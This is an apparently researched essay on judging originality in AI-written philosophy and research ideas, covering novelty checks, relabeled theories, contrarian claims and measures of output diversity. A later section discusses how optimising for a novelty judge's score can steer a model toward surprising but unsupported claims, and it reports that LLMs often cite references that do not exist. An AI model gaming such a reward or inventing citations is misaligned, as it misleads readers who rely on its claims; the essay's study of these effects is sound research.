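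An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence of originality. Suppose 24 of every 100 documents are copies, and a check catches half of them without rejecting any new ideas. Of the 88 documents that pass, 12 are copies, or about 14 per cent. Yet some systems treat an unsuccessful search as sufficient evidence. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), The AI Scientist's model is instructed to call an idea novel if a sufficient search finds no paper that significantly overlaps with it. The model sees the abstracts of the top ten results for each search, so if an old method has been given a new name, its source may not appear among them.

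Every proposal behind these detection rates was a copy, so a detector that called everything a copy would have scored 100 per cent. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for this. They disguised each of 95 recent papers in four ways and gave novelty checks each disguised version with a list of up to 20 papers, including the source. They then removed the source from the list, which left no grounds for rejecting the proposal. They also tested the checks on 400 AI-generated ideas. An LLM had judged that each idea contained a contribution that was absent from the earlier literature and that researchers later published. All the checks in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model.

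| Novelty check | Copies rejected, source listed (of 380) | Copies rejected, source removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford system | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The Stanford system's check caught every copy by rejecting nearly everything. The last two checks show that a recent LLM can usually recognise a disguised source without rejecting so much. Liu and colleagues built ClaimNov themselves. It splits a proposal into up to four claims and rates how fully earlier claims cover each one before a judge decides on the whole proposal. The same model wrote the disguises and judged them, which may have made them easier to detect. The test also gave the checks a short list that included the right paper, so it is weak evidence of how they would perform in an open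 search.

Search has improved, at least in favorable conditions. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which LLMs merged two to four papers into a new one, and competitors had to find the originals among 100,000. The best system's top ten results contained 85 per cent of the sources on average. It looked up each sentence separately, which helps when a paper has several sources. A simple keyword search that gave rare words more weight found 58 per cent, and a search by embedding distance found 45 per cent.

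But the organisers had picked test papers that still contained recognisable traces of their sources. They say keyword search worked because the specialised terms of physics and computer science often survive heavy paraphrase. Numbers can survive too. When Claude traced one of Gupta and Pruthi's disguised proposals to its source, it pointed out that both contained the same claims of an 85 per cent saving in computing and one day of training on a single processor.

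A philosophical thesis has fewer such traces. Hume's account of liberty contains no measurements, and someone can restate it using only common philosophical vocabulary. Thought experiments may partly provide the missing traces, because a theory of knowledge illustrated with a stopped clock is easy to connect with earlier discussions, but an author who invents new cases removes that clue too. Searches for relabeled philosophy therefore probably succeed less often than searches for relabeled computer science, though this is untested.

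### Reasoning or retrieval

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, which first appeared in January 2026, Mossel argues that outsiders can't currently tell whether an LLM reasoned its way to a result or reproduced somebody's work without credit. The companies that make the major commercial models keep their training data private. Even someone with access might miss a result that appears in the data in different words or another language. The user often doesn't intend to deceive anyone. She asks the model whether the result is known, it reports that it found nothing, and she announces a discovery.

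Mossel would accept a claim of AI discovery only if the developers and researchers published the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model, and the full record of the conversation that led to the result. IBM's Granite models already meet the conditions that apply to the developer. Mossel also suggests comparing how well models answer questions that were resolved long ago with how well they answer questions resolved recently. A large drop on the recent questions would suggest that the models are retrieving answers.

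Mossel's case is partly an extrapolation. Researchers have extracted word-for-word passages of training text from language models, and he expects models to reproduce ideas and proofs in the same way. That seems plausible, but copying a sentence and arriving at the same idea are different processes. Finding an argument in the training data would not show that a model copied it, because the model might have worked it out anyway.

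An essay's originality depends on what earlier work contains, not on how the model arrived at its thesis. Uncertainty about how the model arrived at it therefore matters mainly for deciding whether to call the essay plagiarism and for judging what the model can do.

### Banning the disputed word

A judge who finds an older essay that may state the same view as a new one still has to decide whether the new essay changes the view or only the wording. Gupta and Pruthi's experts could match two methods step by step, but a philosophical view has no procedure to match, so the judge needs another way to decide.

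David Chalmers, one of the judges of the AI Philosophy Competition, offers a suitable test in *Verbal Disputes*. He designed it for arguments in which two people may only be using a word differently. They stop using the word and try to restate their disagreement without it. If they still disagree about a restatement, the dispute is about more than the word. If they agree about everything else, the dispute was probably verbal.

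In an example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they stop using the phrase "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel and that he never gets from its front to its side to its back.

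Giving up a disputed term can also show that a dispute is real. For example, one philosopher says that free will is compatible with determinism and another denies it. They stop using the term "free will" but still disagree about whether anyone can deserve blame for an act that earlier events made inevitable. Rudolf Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher, dismissed many traditional problems as confusions about language. Chalmers says in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* that more philosophical disputes are substantive than Carnap believed.

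Views that sound like opposites can turn out to be the same. Illusionists say that there are no conscious states, because consciousness would need features that nothing physical could have. A posteriori physicalists say that conscious states exist and are physical. Both sides hold that everything in concrete reality is physical. David Papineau argues in *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* that they differ only about how to make an indeterminate term precise, and that they should stop looking for arguments to settle the dispute. His diagnosis is open to challenge, but if he is right, a philosopher could switch from one view to the other and appear to change position dramatically without believing anything new about what exists.

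A judge can apply Chalmers's test to originality by asking what a new essay's author and an earlier philosopher would disagree about if neither could use their special terms. Chalmers designed the test for people who are already in a dispute, but here the earlier philosopher may be dead and the new author may never have heard of her.

### A "new" theory of personal identity

A theory of personal identity explains what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. According to the psychological continuity theory, which goes back to John Locke, a later person is you if overlapping chains of memories, plans, beliefs and character traits connect her to you. Most versions also require that nobody else is connected to you equally well.

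A hypothetical AI-written essay defends the "authorship theory" in these words: "Philosophers have looked for the self in memory. They should have looked for the author. You survive as long as someone continues your story from the inside, and only one person does." The essay then applies the theory to three standard cases.

In teleportation, a machine scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars from new matter. In fission, surgeons transplant each half of her brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with her memories and character. In total amnesia, an illness permanently destroys all her memories, plans and character traits, but her body lives on.

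| Case | Psychological continuity | Authorship theory | Authorship theory without "author" or "story" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleportation | She survives, because her memories, plans and character continue | She survives, because the author resumes her story | The person on Mars remembers her life and goes on with her plans |
| Fission | She is neither patient, because both continue her psychology equally well | She is neither patient, because two people continue the story | Two people remember her life and go on with her plans |
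| Total amnesia | She does not survive, because no psychological connections remain | She does not survive, because the story has lost its author | Nobody remembers her life or goes on with her plans |

The essay reaches the same verdicts as the older position and, without its special terms, gives the same reasons. A judge who bans those terms also has to ban any replacements, such as "still the one holding the pen" if the essay's author gives that answer about the person on Mars.

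The essay might add the surprising consequence that fission isn't as bad as death, because the story continues in two people. This would not make the essay original, because Derek Parfit had argued by 1971 that fission can preserve what matters in survival even if the original person no longer exists.

The cases do separate views that differ in substance. Animalists, who hold that each of us is a human organism, conclude that the traveller dies in the machine and the amnesiac survives, which reverses two of the three verdicts.

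Two theories can agree on all three cases and still be different positions. Take the theory that a later person is you if your community would hold her to your promises. In a community that enforces promises only where there is psychological continuity, this theory gives the same answers as Locke's, but for a different reason. That reason suggests a fourth case to test. If the community began holding amnesiacs to their old promises, the traveller would survive total amnesia on the promise theory but not on Locke's. Miranda Vilchis separates terms, concepts and the things that concepts pick out. On her distinction, the authorship theory changes only the terms, while the promise theory has a different concept that picks out the same people as long as the customs stay the same.

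The authorship theory might also change into a different theory when its author is questioned. Suppose the author says that to continue a story you must accept its earlier chapters as your own. A man who clearly remembers the crimes of his youth but entirely disowns them would then be a different person from the one who committed them. Under the psychological continuity theory in the table, he is the same person, so the amended theory differs from it in substance. It may still not be original, because Marya Schechtman published a narrative account of identity in 1996. The judge would have to run the test again with her book.

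The test works badly with very basic terms. If two people disagree about what someone ought to do, nearly every restatement will need "should", "reason" or another word with the same function. The test also can't always distinguish a new theory from a change of subject. According to *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, the method is helpful but doesn't include a theory of topics. If someone uses "same person" to mean "person we should punish", banning the phrase will reveal the difference in meaning but not whether she is still discussing identity.

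An LLM judge could fill in a table like the one above for any new theory, and researchers could test the judge's reliability on pairs of theories that experts have already classified. The test would need to include pairs that reach the same verdicts for different reasons, because a judge that compared only verdicts would mistake the promise theory for a relabeling.

### One trait under two names

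In 1927, the psychologist Truman Kelley named this mistake the "jangle fallacy": assuming that two things are different because they have different names. He was criticizing the belief that tests of intelligence and tests of school achievement measured largely separate abilities.

A recent example is grit, which Angela Duckworth and her colleagues introduced in 2007 as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Psychologists already had a trait called conscientiousness, which covers being hard-working, organised and self-disciplined. The 2007 paper reported a correlation of 0.77 between the two. In *Much Ado About Grit* (2017), Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms combined 88 samples with 66,807 people and estimated the correlation at 0.84, which means the traits share about 71 per cent of their variance (0.84 squared).

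That estimate allows for the unreliability of questionnaires, which makes traits look less alike than they are. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

For example, an observed correlation of 0.67 between two tests that each have a reliability of 0.8 becomes 0.67 / 0.8, or about 0.84.

Two traits can be strongly correlated and still be different, as arm length and leg length are, so psychologists also test whether the new measure predicts anything the old one doesn't. Credé and his colleagues found that the perseverance part of grit still helped to predict academic performance after they accounted for conscientiousness. Grit as a whole looks mostly like an old trait with a new name, but perseverance may add something.

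Philosophers can ask a similar question about a theory by looking for a case in which it gives a new verdict or a better reason. They can't meaningfully express the overlap as a percentage, because it would depend on which cases they counted. Agreement on 99 ordinary cases of survival means little if the two theories imply different verdicts about teleportation.

### Maps of positions

A map of existing philosophical positions could make predecessors easier to find. Max Noichl built a small one from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI for an essay that AI Impacts published. One language model picked out phrases that might name a position or an argument. Then GPT-4o recorded each position's label, a definition drawn from the paper, the passage where the author took a stance, and a number from −1 for rejecting the position to 1 for defending it.

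The result contained 6,059 positions. Noichl placed papers near each other if they used similar language or took similar stances, so papers that disagreed about the same topic formed separate groups. For example, papers defending and papers criticizing the Chinese room, John Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, fell into different groups.

The definitions are more useful than the labels for detecting relabeled positions. Someone checking the authorship theory would find nothing under "authorship", but a definition that mentioned overlapping memories and plans might lead her to psychological continuity. The map itself may list some views under several names, though. Noichl gave GPT-4o the earlier list of phrases to keep the names consistent, but nearly six positions for every paper is still a lot.

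A map made for originality checks could also record each theory's verdicts on standard cases. Twenty cases with two possible verdicts each allow more than a million patterns, so a new theory's pattern could lead to likely predecessors even if they used different vocabulary. The patterns would be less selective than that number suggests, because most theories agree about the easy cases and few authors discuss all twenty. Someone would also have to work out the missing verdicts, and an LLM could make mistakes doing this. Noichl's map covers one field, in English, with 2024 models, so a search that could lead back to Hume would need a much larger map.

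### When an old idea is worth restating

A precise restatement can make an old view easier to understand or reveal a gap that nobody had noticed. A new term may be worth having because it is convenient. The authorship theory might help someone who understands stories better than chains of memory.

Rediscovery has some value too. If two people reach the same conclusion independently, that is some evidence that they reasoned well, although they may have shared mistaken assumptions. An LLM's agreement with Locke is much weaker evidence, since the LLM was probably trained on a great deal of writing about him.

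Even Gettier had predecessors. In 1948, fifteen years before Gettier's paper, Bertrand Russell described a man who forms a true belief about the time by looking at a stopped clock. In the eighth century, the Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who mistakes a mirage for water and then happens to find water under a rock in the same place. But Russell used the clock to show that a true belief may fall short of knowledge, not to challenge the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Gettier was original in using such cases against that view. His paper also drew philosophers' attention to a problem they had mostly overlooked.

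An essay could keep nearly every sentence of the authorship theory without misleading anyone if it called itself "Locke's theory in the language of fiction". But asking an LLM to credit its sources as it writes may not work. When Gupta and Pruthi asked LLMs to cite their sources, the models typically named a few well-known papers. Gupta and Pruthi also cite a 2024 finding that 78 to 90 per cent of the references LLMs gave without a search tool did not exist. Newer systems with good search tools should invent far fewer references, but they can still cite a real paper that isn't the source of the idea. It is safer to search again after the essay is finished, using a plain statement of its thesis and reasons without the new terms.

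## Contrarian claims made for the sake of surprise

Negating a sentence that everyone accepts takes even less work than renaming an old theory, and a search for earlier work is less likely to show that the result is unoriginal. Few people have ever defended the claim that pain is good for whoever feels it, so a search may correctly find no predecessor, even if the claim adds nothing.

### Denying what the audience assumes

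*That's Interesting!* (Davis, 1971) described a formula for contrarian claims half a century before anyone could automate it. Davis, a sociologist, examined a large number of famous social theories to learn why they had become famous, and found that he could restate every one as "What seems to be X is in reality non-X." For example, people regarded suicide as an individual act until Émile Durkheim treated it as a feature of societies. Howard Becker claimed that someone behaves oddly because others call him deviant, where people had assumed the reverse.

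Davis sorted these theories into twelve types, which mostly come in opposed pairs. For example, a theorist can claim that a phenomenon his audience thinks is simple is actually complex, or the reverse. Davis therefore thought it was easy to find a claim that denies an assumption, but hard to find out what an audience assumes, because assumptions vary between generations, disciplines and schools of thought. Identifying these assumptions is probably easier for a language model than for most people, because its training text contains so much of what people take for granted.

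A contrarian claim can also deny too much. Davis thought that audiences dismiss a claim as obvious if it confirms their assumptions, as irrelevant if it has no bearing on them, and as absurd if it denies all of them at once. By this standard, audiences would dismiss as absurd the claim that nobody has ever had the slightest reason to keep a promise. The claim that a promise gives a reason to the person who hears it, not to the person who makes it, denies only one assumption and might be better received.

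Davis noted that when an audience is divided, a theorist can manufacture a consensus to attack. An essay might report that Kantians and utilitarians disagree about why people should keep promises, say that both assume promises bind the person who makes them, and then deny that assumption. If hardly anyone holds the assumption a theorist attacks, readers will complain of a straw man.

Davis looked only at theories that had already become famous, so he couldn't tell whether forgotten ones denied their audience's assumptions just as often. He also limited himself to empirical theories, so applying his account to philosophy is an inference. But his own paper is a good example of what he describes, because it opens by rejecting the belief that theorists become great because their theories are true.

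### Interest and truth

Davis wanted social scientists to learn to produce interesting theories deliberately, and management researchers took up the idea most eagerly. In *What's Wrong with Writing and Publishing Interesting Academic Articles?*, Tsang (2021) objects that science aims to explain things and solve problems. An explanation of a disease is no better for being surprising. He argues that a demand for surprise encourages researchers to invent hypotheses after seeing their results and discourages them from repeating earlier studies. He doesn't object to interesting work as long as being interesting doesn't outweigh more important qualities.

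His criticism started a debate, which Wright, Emich and colleagues continued in a set of short replies, *Advocacy and the Search for Truth in Management Scholarship*. Stratos Ramoglou reports that his first attempt to publish a paper failed because its explanations were obviously true. He adds that if Davis is right that a theory's success depends more on being interesting than on being true, people should be particularly suspicious of interesting research. Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein say that the demand for novelty encourages scholars to dress up ordinary findings and is probably one reason labels have multiplied.

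Others defended Davis, at least in part. Jone Pearce thinks editors recommend his paper because so many submissions are useless, and Davis also said a theory must have practical consequences to be truly interesting. Neal Ashkanasy argues that experts can check their first excitement against what they know. Jean Bartunek, Sven Kunisch and David Denyer point out that medicine benefited when people questioned bloodletting, but want such challenges to be rigorous.

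These replies show that a surprising claim can be valuable, but not that surprise is a reason to believe it. The Mack Institute's *Novelty is Overrated* suggests that surprise may even be a bad sign, since a finding can be counterintuitive simply because it is idiosyncratic.

### How often an undefended thesis is true

Suppose an area of philosophy has 1,000 possible theses, and 100 of them are true. Philosophers have defended 60 of the true ones and 90 of the false ones.

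| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Undefended | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A judge who rewards a thesis for having no defenders steers authors towards the second row, where about 19 in 20 theses are false.

The example assumes that philosophers are good at choosing what to defend, since they have defended 60 per cent of the true theses but only 10 per cent of the false ones. If they had defended 15 per cent of each, they would have defended 15 true theses and 135 false ones, and a thesis would have a 10 per cent chance of being true whether or not anyone had defended it. If they had chosen theses for their shock value, the undefended ones might even be more likely to be true than the defended ones.

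The reason nobody has defended a thesis also matters. Suppose philosophers have never thought of 300 of the 850 undefended theses, and have considered and rejected the other 550. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second are true, a thesis that nobody has thought of has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and a rejected one has less than a 2 per cent chance. Contrarian claims mostly belong to the rejected group, since anyone who accepts a view has usually considered its opposite, at least briefly. A thesis that needs a new concept or a recent scientific discovery is more likely to be one that nobody has thought of.

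A good argument can make up for a low starting probability. Suppose true theses receive arguments as good as the essay's ten times as often as false ones do. The odds for an undefended thesis start at 40 to 810, and the argument raises them to 400 to 810, or a probability of about 33 per cent. The same argument would raise a thesis from the first row to about 87 per cent. An author who goes against informed opinion therefore needs a much stronger argument, such as Gettier's, to reach the same level of confidence.

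The table doesn't apply to bare denials. If a defended thesis has a 40 per cent chance of being true, its denial has a 60 per cent chance. Denying a disputed theory is therefore quite safe, but it surprises few people because many philosophers already reject the theory. A denial is surprising when it rejects something that nearly everyone in a field accepts. If such a consensus is right nine times in ten, its denial is right only once in ten.

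### Arguing for views one does not hold

Someone who publishes a contrarian paper need not believe it. *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* (Plakias, 2022) defends philosophers who publish claims they don't believe. In one of its cases, a philosopher finds a good answer to an objection against moral non-naturalism, the view that moral facts are not part of the natural world. He publishes it even though he isn't a non-naturalist. Referees assess the answer without knowing his name, and learning later what he believes shouldn't change their verdict.

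Plakias also argues that requiring belief would favour the arrogant. A modest philosopher who sees equally able colleagues disagree with her may be unable to believe her own conclusion. Belief isn't a very reliable guide either, because people tend to become convinced of a position they are assigned to defend.

Buckwalter (2023), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, replies that people can't simply choose their beliefs. Beliefs respond to evidence, so an author's belief is at least slight evidence that a claim is true. Nobody can read every paper, so he would rather have the ones whose authors believe them. The philosopher in Plakias's case could still publish if he claimed only to have answered one objection. Plakias doubts that such careful papers attract as much attention. An essay that gives a roughly 50 per cent chance that we live in a computer simulation is interesting partly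 because others have said outright that we do. Some authors distrust their own judgment rather than their evidence, and rewording a claim can't fix that.

Two other philosophers would allow publishing claims one doesn't believe only in some cases. Will Fleisher separates claims meant to start a debate from claims that readers take on trust, such as a report of what somebody else's paper says, and requires belief only for the second kind. Plakias answers that one sentence can be both. If an author calls a historical figure a moral realist, a student may take the claim on trust while a specialist debates it. Sarıhan says that an author who disbelieves her own conclusion normally has a reason, and that hiding a substantive reason from readers is wrong.

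Sarıhan's condition is the easiest to apply to an AI system, because a judge can check whether an essay gives the best reason for rejecting its thesis without deciding whether a language model has beliefs. Buckwalter's argument identifies one thing readers lose when a model writes the essay, which is evidence that someone found the reasons convincing. Hardly anyone can sincerely believe that there is never any reason to keep a promise, so a belief norm would keep most human authors from defending that claim, but a model can defend it on request.

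### The strongest case for dissent

In the example of 1,000 theses, 40 of the 100 true ones have no defender, and nobody will find them if everyone sticks to the first row. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case for hearing unpopular opinions. A rejected opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it forget why they hold the opposite view, which becomes what Mill called a "dead dogma".

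Mill thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should invent some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. A language model seems well suited to this job. But Mill also thought that students should hear an opposing case from someone who believes it, because they will defend it in earnest.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave dissent a different justification. A group can do better if some of its members pursue an approach that all of them consider less promising. Suppose ten philosophers are working on a problem. Approach A has a 60 per cent chance of being right, approach B has a 20 per cent chance, and they can't both be right. Each person working on the right approach has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the solution, so

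chance that n people find it = 1 − 0.5ⁿ

| People on A | People on B | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 75% |
| 6 | 4 | 78% |

The tenth person on A adds almost nothing, whereas the first person on B adds ten percentage points. But if everyone picks the approach most likely to be right, all ten will pick A.

Kitcher argued that a desire for credit can improve how a group divides its work between approaches. Suppose the credit for a solution goes at random to one of the people on the successful approach. With all ten people on approach A, each has about a 6 per cent chance of the credit, and someone who moves to approach B has a 10 per cent chance. A second person also gains by moving (7.5 per cent instead of 6.7), but a third would lose, so the group settles at eight on A and two on B, which is most of the way to the best division.

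This is a good argument for rewarding some dissent, but it depends on B having a real chance of being right. If the four dissenters worked on an approach with a 1 per cent chance of being right, the group's chance of success would be 60 per cent, the same as if everyone had stayed on A. A bonus for doing what others don't would reward work on either approach equally.

Later models also give mixed support for avoiding common approaches. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated scientists searching a landscape where height represented the importance of what they would find. "Mavericks", who avoided approaches others had tried, did very well. In 2015, Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson identified errors behind these conclusions and argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the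 best strategy.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) presents a model in which dissent is most useful when it lasts long enough for a group to test two options and then ends. The group may abandon the better option too early after a run of bad luck. This is less likely if its members are stubborn or hear about only some of each other's results. But if they are stubborn and also hear about only some results, they may never agree, even after the evidence has become clear.

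### Telling useful dissent from gratuitous dissent

A judge can start by imagining that the prevailing opinion in the field were reversed. An author who simply contradicts that opinion would then defend the opposite thesis, but Gettier could still have used the same cases.

Most people accept that pain is bad for the person who feels it. A contrarian essay might claim that pain is good for us and that philosophers have been too timid to admit it. A better essay might start from pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients say they feel pain but don't seem to mind it. It could conclude that what makes pain bad is something these patients lack, and that pain without it may not be bad. This conclusion would be worth considering even if most people already believed it. It is also much weaker than the contrarian claim, as conclusions often are when they are based on the evidence rather than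 on what will surprise readers. Philosophers have discussed asymbolia for decades, so the better essay would still require a search for earlier work.

Useful dissent also addresses the reasons for the accepted view. Someone who claims that promises give us no reasons to act should explain why people feel wronged by broken promises, and whether the argument also rules out reasons to repay a debt. An essay that ignores these questions fails to address the strongest evidence against it.

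The judge should check that the view under attack has defenders. If an essay says that philosophers have always assumed something, the judge can ask for three who state it and read the passages. Otherwise, an LLM judge might accept Davis's manufactured consensus because it sounds like a normal introduction.

An improbable thesis can pass all of these checks. Kitcher's approach B is probably wrong, but two or more people should still work on it. Its defenders should be able to explain why it might be right, and they should present it as unlikely.

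### Do language models prefer safe opinions?

By default, language models have seemed too conventional rather than too contrarian. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 philosophers at 14 American departments for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*. Those with little experience with language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. Some found the models useful for teaching or for learning about a topic, but none was convinced that they could reliably help with serious philosophical thinking. Interviewees called the models "bland" and "cowardly", and complained that they presented every side and avoided judgment.

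The philosophers also found it easy to talk the models into contradicting themselves. The models' neutrality may therefore have been shallow. If so, a user could have gotten an outrageous thesis from them with little effort. These were 2024 models, and the interviews recorded impressions rather than measurements.

*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* describes an informal test that asked five models how they would answer 40 questions from a large survey of professional philosophers if they had opinions. Four of them, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, gave essentially the same answer to roughly two thirds of the questions. All four chose compatibilism about free will, moral realism and physicalism about the mind. They differed on some famous puzzles. For example, GPT-4o was the only one of the four that would push a man off a footbridge to save others.

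The author used one prompt and published one set of short answers, and all these models are now old. The prompt's wording may also have encouraged safe replies. Still, the agreement among the answers is striking, given how little philosophers agree on.

The models sometimes share an opinion that most philosophers don't hold. All four said that laws of nature are Humean, meaning that they only describe regularities and don't make anything happen. In the original survey, about 54 per cent of philosophers leaned towards the non-Humean view and 31 per cent towards the Humean one. If LLM judges have the same preference as these four models, an essay against Humean laws might surprise them while saying what most philosophers already think. Anyone who rewards surprise should therefore specify which readers an essay has to surprise.

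A model's conventional defaults do little to prevent contrarian claims once someone selects for surprise. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's drafts are contrarian, but the judge ranks any contrarian draft above all the others. The judge will then pick a contrarian draft from about 18 per cent of batches of ten and about 98 per cent of batches of 200. In training, relabeling may still prevail at first because contrarian drafts are rare.

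In the closest measured case, Yang and Shi ran an automatic search for instructions that would score highly with a judge of novelty and quality. The search steered the model away from the hypotheses that were most often true. This was a single search about image-recognition networks, so the claim that a novelty reward would do the same to philosophy essays is only an inference.

Researchers could test this by asking a current model for short essays on each survey question, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that rewards originality, and then repeating the comparison after training the model on a novelty score. A shift towards minority positions would not be enough to show gratuitous dissent, because the model might have found good arguments for them. Philosophers would also have to grade the arguments without knowing which prompt or model produced them. If the positions became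 more unusual but the arguments did not improve, the reward would be encouraging claims made for surprise.

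## Variants that change little

Trivial variants are easy to produce in large numbers. Suppose that, on some theory, a mental state is conscious when enough mental systems share its information. To make this precise, an author has to fill in details. The table lists six of these details, with four options for each. This invented theory resembles the global workspace theory that Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s.

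| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How many systems, such as memory and speech, must share the information | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| How long they must share it | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 seconds |
| What they must consist of | Neurons, any living cells, any physical material, anything at all |
| What they must do with it | Receive it, store it, be able to act on it, act on it |
| What else the subject needs | Nothing, a body, a sense of time, a sense of self |
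| What the theory calls the sharing | Broadcast, resonance, chorus, convergence |

Any option in one row can be combined with any option in the others, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 versions. A language model could write an essay defending each one, and philosophers have probably never considered most of them. The last row changes only the theory's vocabulary, so there are at most 1,024 different views.

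In one version, a state is conscious if three systems made of neurons can act on its information for at least 0.2 seconds. An author could raise the time to 0.3 seconds or allow systems made of any physical material.

| Case | 0.2 seconds, neurons | 0.3 seconds, neurons | 0.2 seconds, any material |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's systems share information about an injury for a minute | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
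| A person's systems share information about a click for 0.25 seconds | Conscious | Not conscious | Conscious |
| A robot's systems share information about damage for a minute | Not conscious | Not conscious | Conscious |

Both changes alter a verdict, as would changing almost any number in a definition, so it isn't enough to ask whether a variant disagrees with the original about some case. Nobody has a firm opinion about the click, and the author has given no reason to prefer 0.3 seconds. The change would be worth discussing if, for example, experiments showed that people can report a click only when the information lasts that long.

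Allowing any material changes the answer to whether a robot could be in pain, which affects how people ought to treat it. It also changes why the injured person's state counts as conscious, because the sharing alone now makes it so and neurons are just one way to achieve that sharing. The difference is real but not original, since functionalists have said much the same for decades.

Each version differs from 18 others in only one choice. If the number of systems, the time and the name never matter, half of those 18 are trivial variants, and the 4,096 versions contain only 64 meaningfully different views. Scoring may not remove the trivial variants, because the LLM judges in RQ-Bench did not mark research questions down for being narrow.

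### Counting distinct ideas

Measuring how varied a model's ideas are requires a rule for when two ideas count as the same. In 2024, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each topic, with the titles of its earlier ideas in the prompt and an instruction not to repeat them. They converted the ideas into embeddings and counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates. New ideas became rarer with each batch and their total levelled off, so asking for thousands more would have added little.

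The figure of 200 depends on the threshold, which Si and colleagues chose after inspecting pairs of ideas. It can also depend on the order in which the model writes the ideas. Suppose ideas A and B have a similarity of 0.85, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of 0.6. If the model writes them in the order A, B, C, then B counts as a duplicate of A and C as a duplicate of B, which leaves one distinct idea. If the order is A, C, B, only B counts as a duplicate, which leaves two.

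A threshold can also merge ideas that differ in substance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the responses into ideas. The Stanford rule compares each idea with every earlier one, so the risk of a false match would grow with the number of earlier ideas. If each comparison had an independent 20 per cent chance of error, an idea that differed from ten earlier ones would have an 89 per cent chance of being counted as a duplicate (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

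That calculation is only a warning, because the Stanford team used a different embedding model and different texts. But it suggests the 200 may leave out some ideas that really were different. Si and colleagues also had no set of 4,000 human ideas on one topic to compare with, and the number of distinct human ideas would presumably level off too.

For philosophy, the threshold could err in both directions. Essays defending the neuron version and the any-material version might differ in only a few sentences and so count as duplicates. The authorship theory of personal identity might count as distinct from Locke's only because its vocabulary differs.

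Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, avoided a threshold by averaging the distances between all pairs of ideas. But an average doesn't show how the ideas are grouped. Ten ideas that are all 0.2 apart have an average distance of 0.2, and so does a set of ten made up of two ideas 0.36 apart, each repeated five times.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) give a more useful rule in *NoveltyBench*. They count two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier, which agreed with the human labels on 79 of the remaining 100.

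They then gave 20 models 1,100 prompts, ranging from requests for a riddle to real questions from ChatGPT users, and collected ten answers to each. GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers on average and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.0. Smaller models often gave more. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters averaged 6.7 and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion averaged 3.2, although many of the smaller model's answers were poor. The eight researchers also answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most models.

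The classifier's mistakes make the exact counts hard to interpret. If it misjudged one pair in five at random, it would count ten rewordings of one answer as about two answers, and ten different answers as five or six. The 6.7 shows that its errors were not random in this way, but the difference between counts of 2 and 3 may not mean much.

### Sameness across models

A philosopher whose model repeats itself might gain little by collecting ideas from several models, because different models also tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times per request. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For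 one request, two models from the same company produced an identical motto.

Jiang and colleagues' reference point is the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, but they say this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues show that answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a length and a style. Some convergence remains after allowing for this. In a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of Jiang and colleagues' pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

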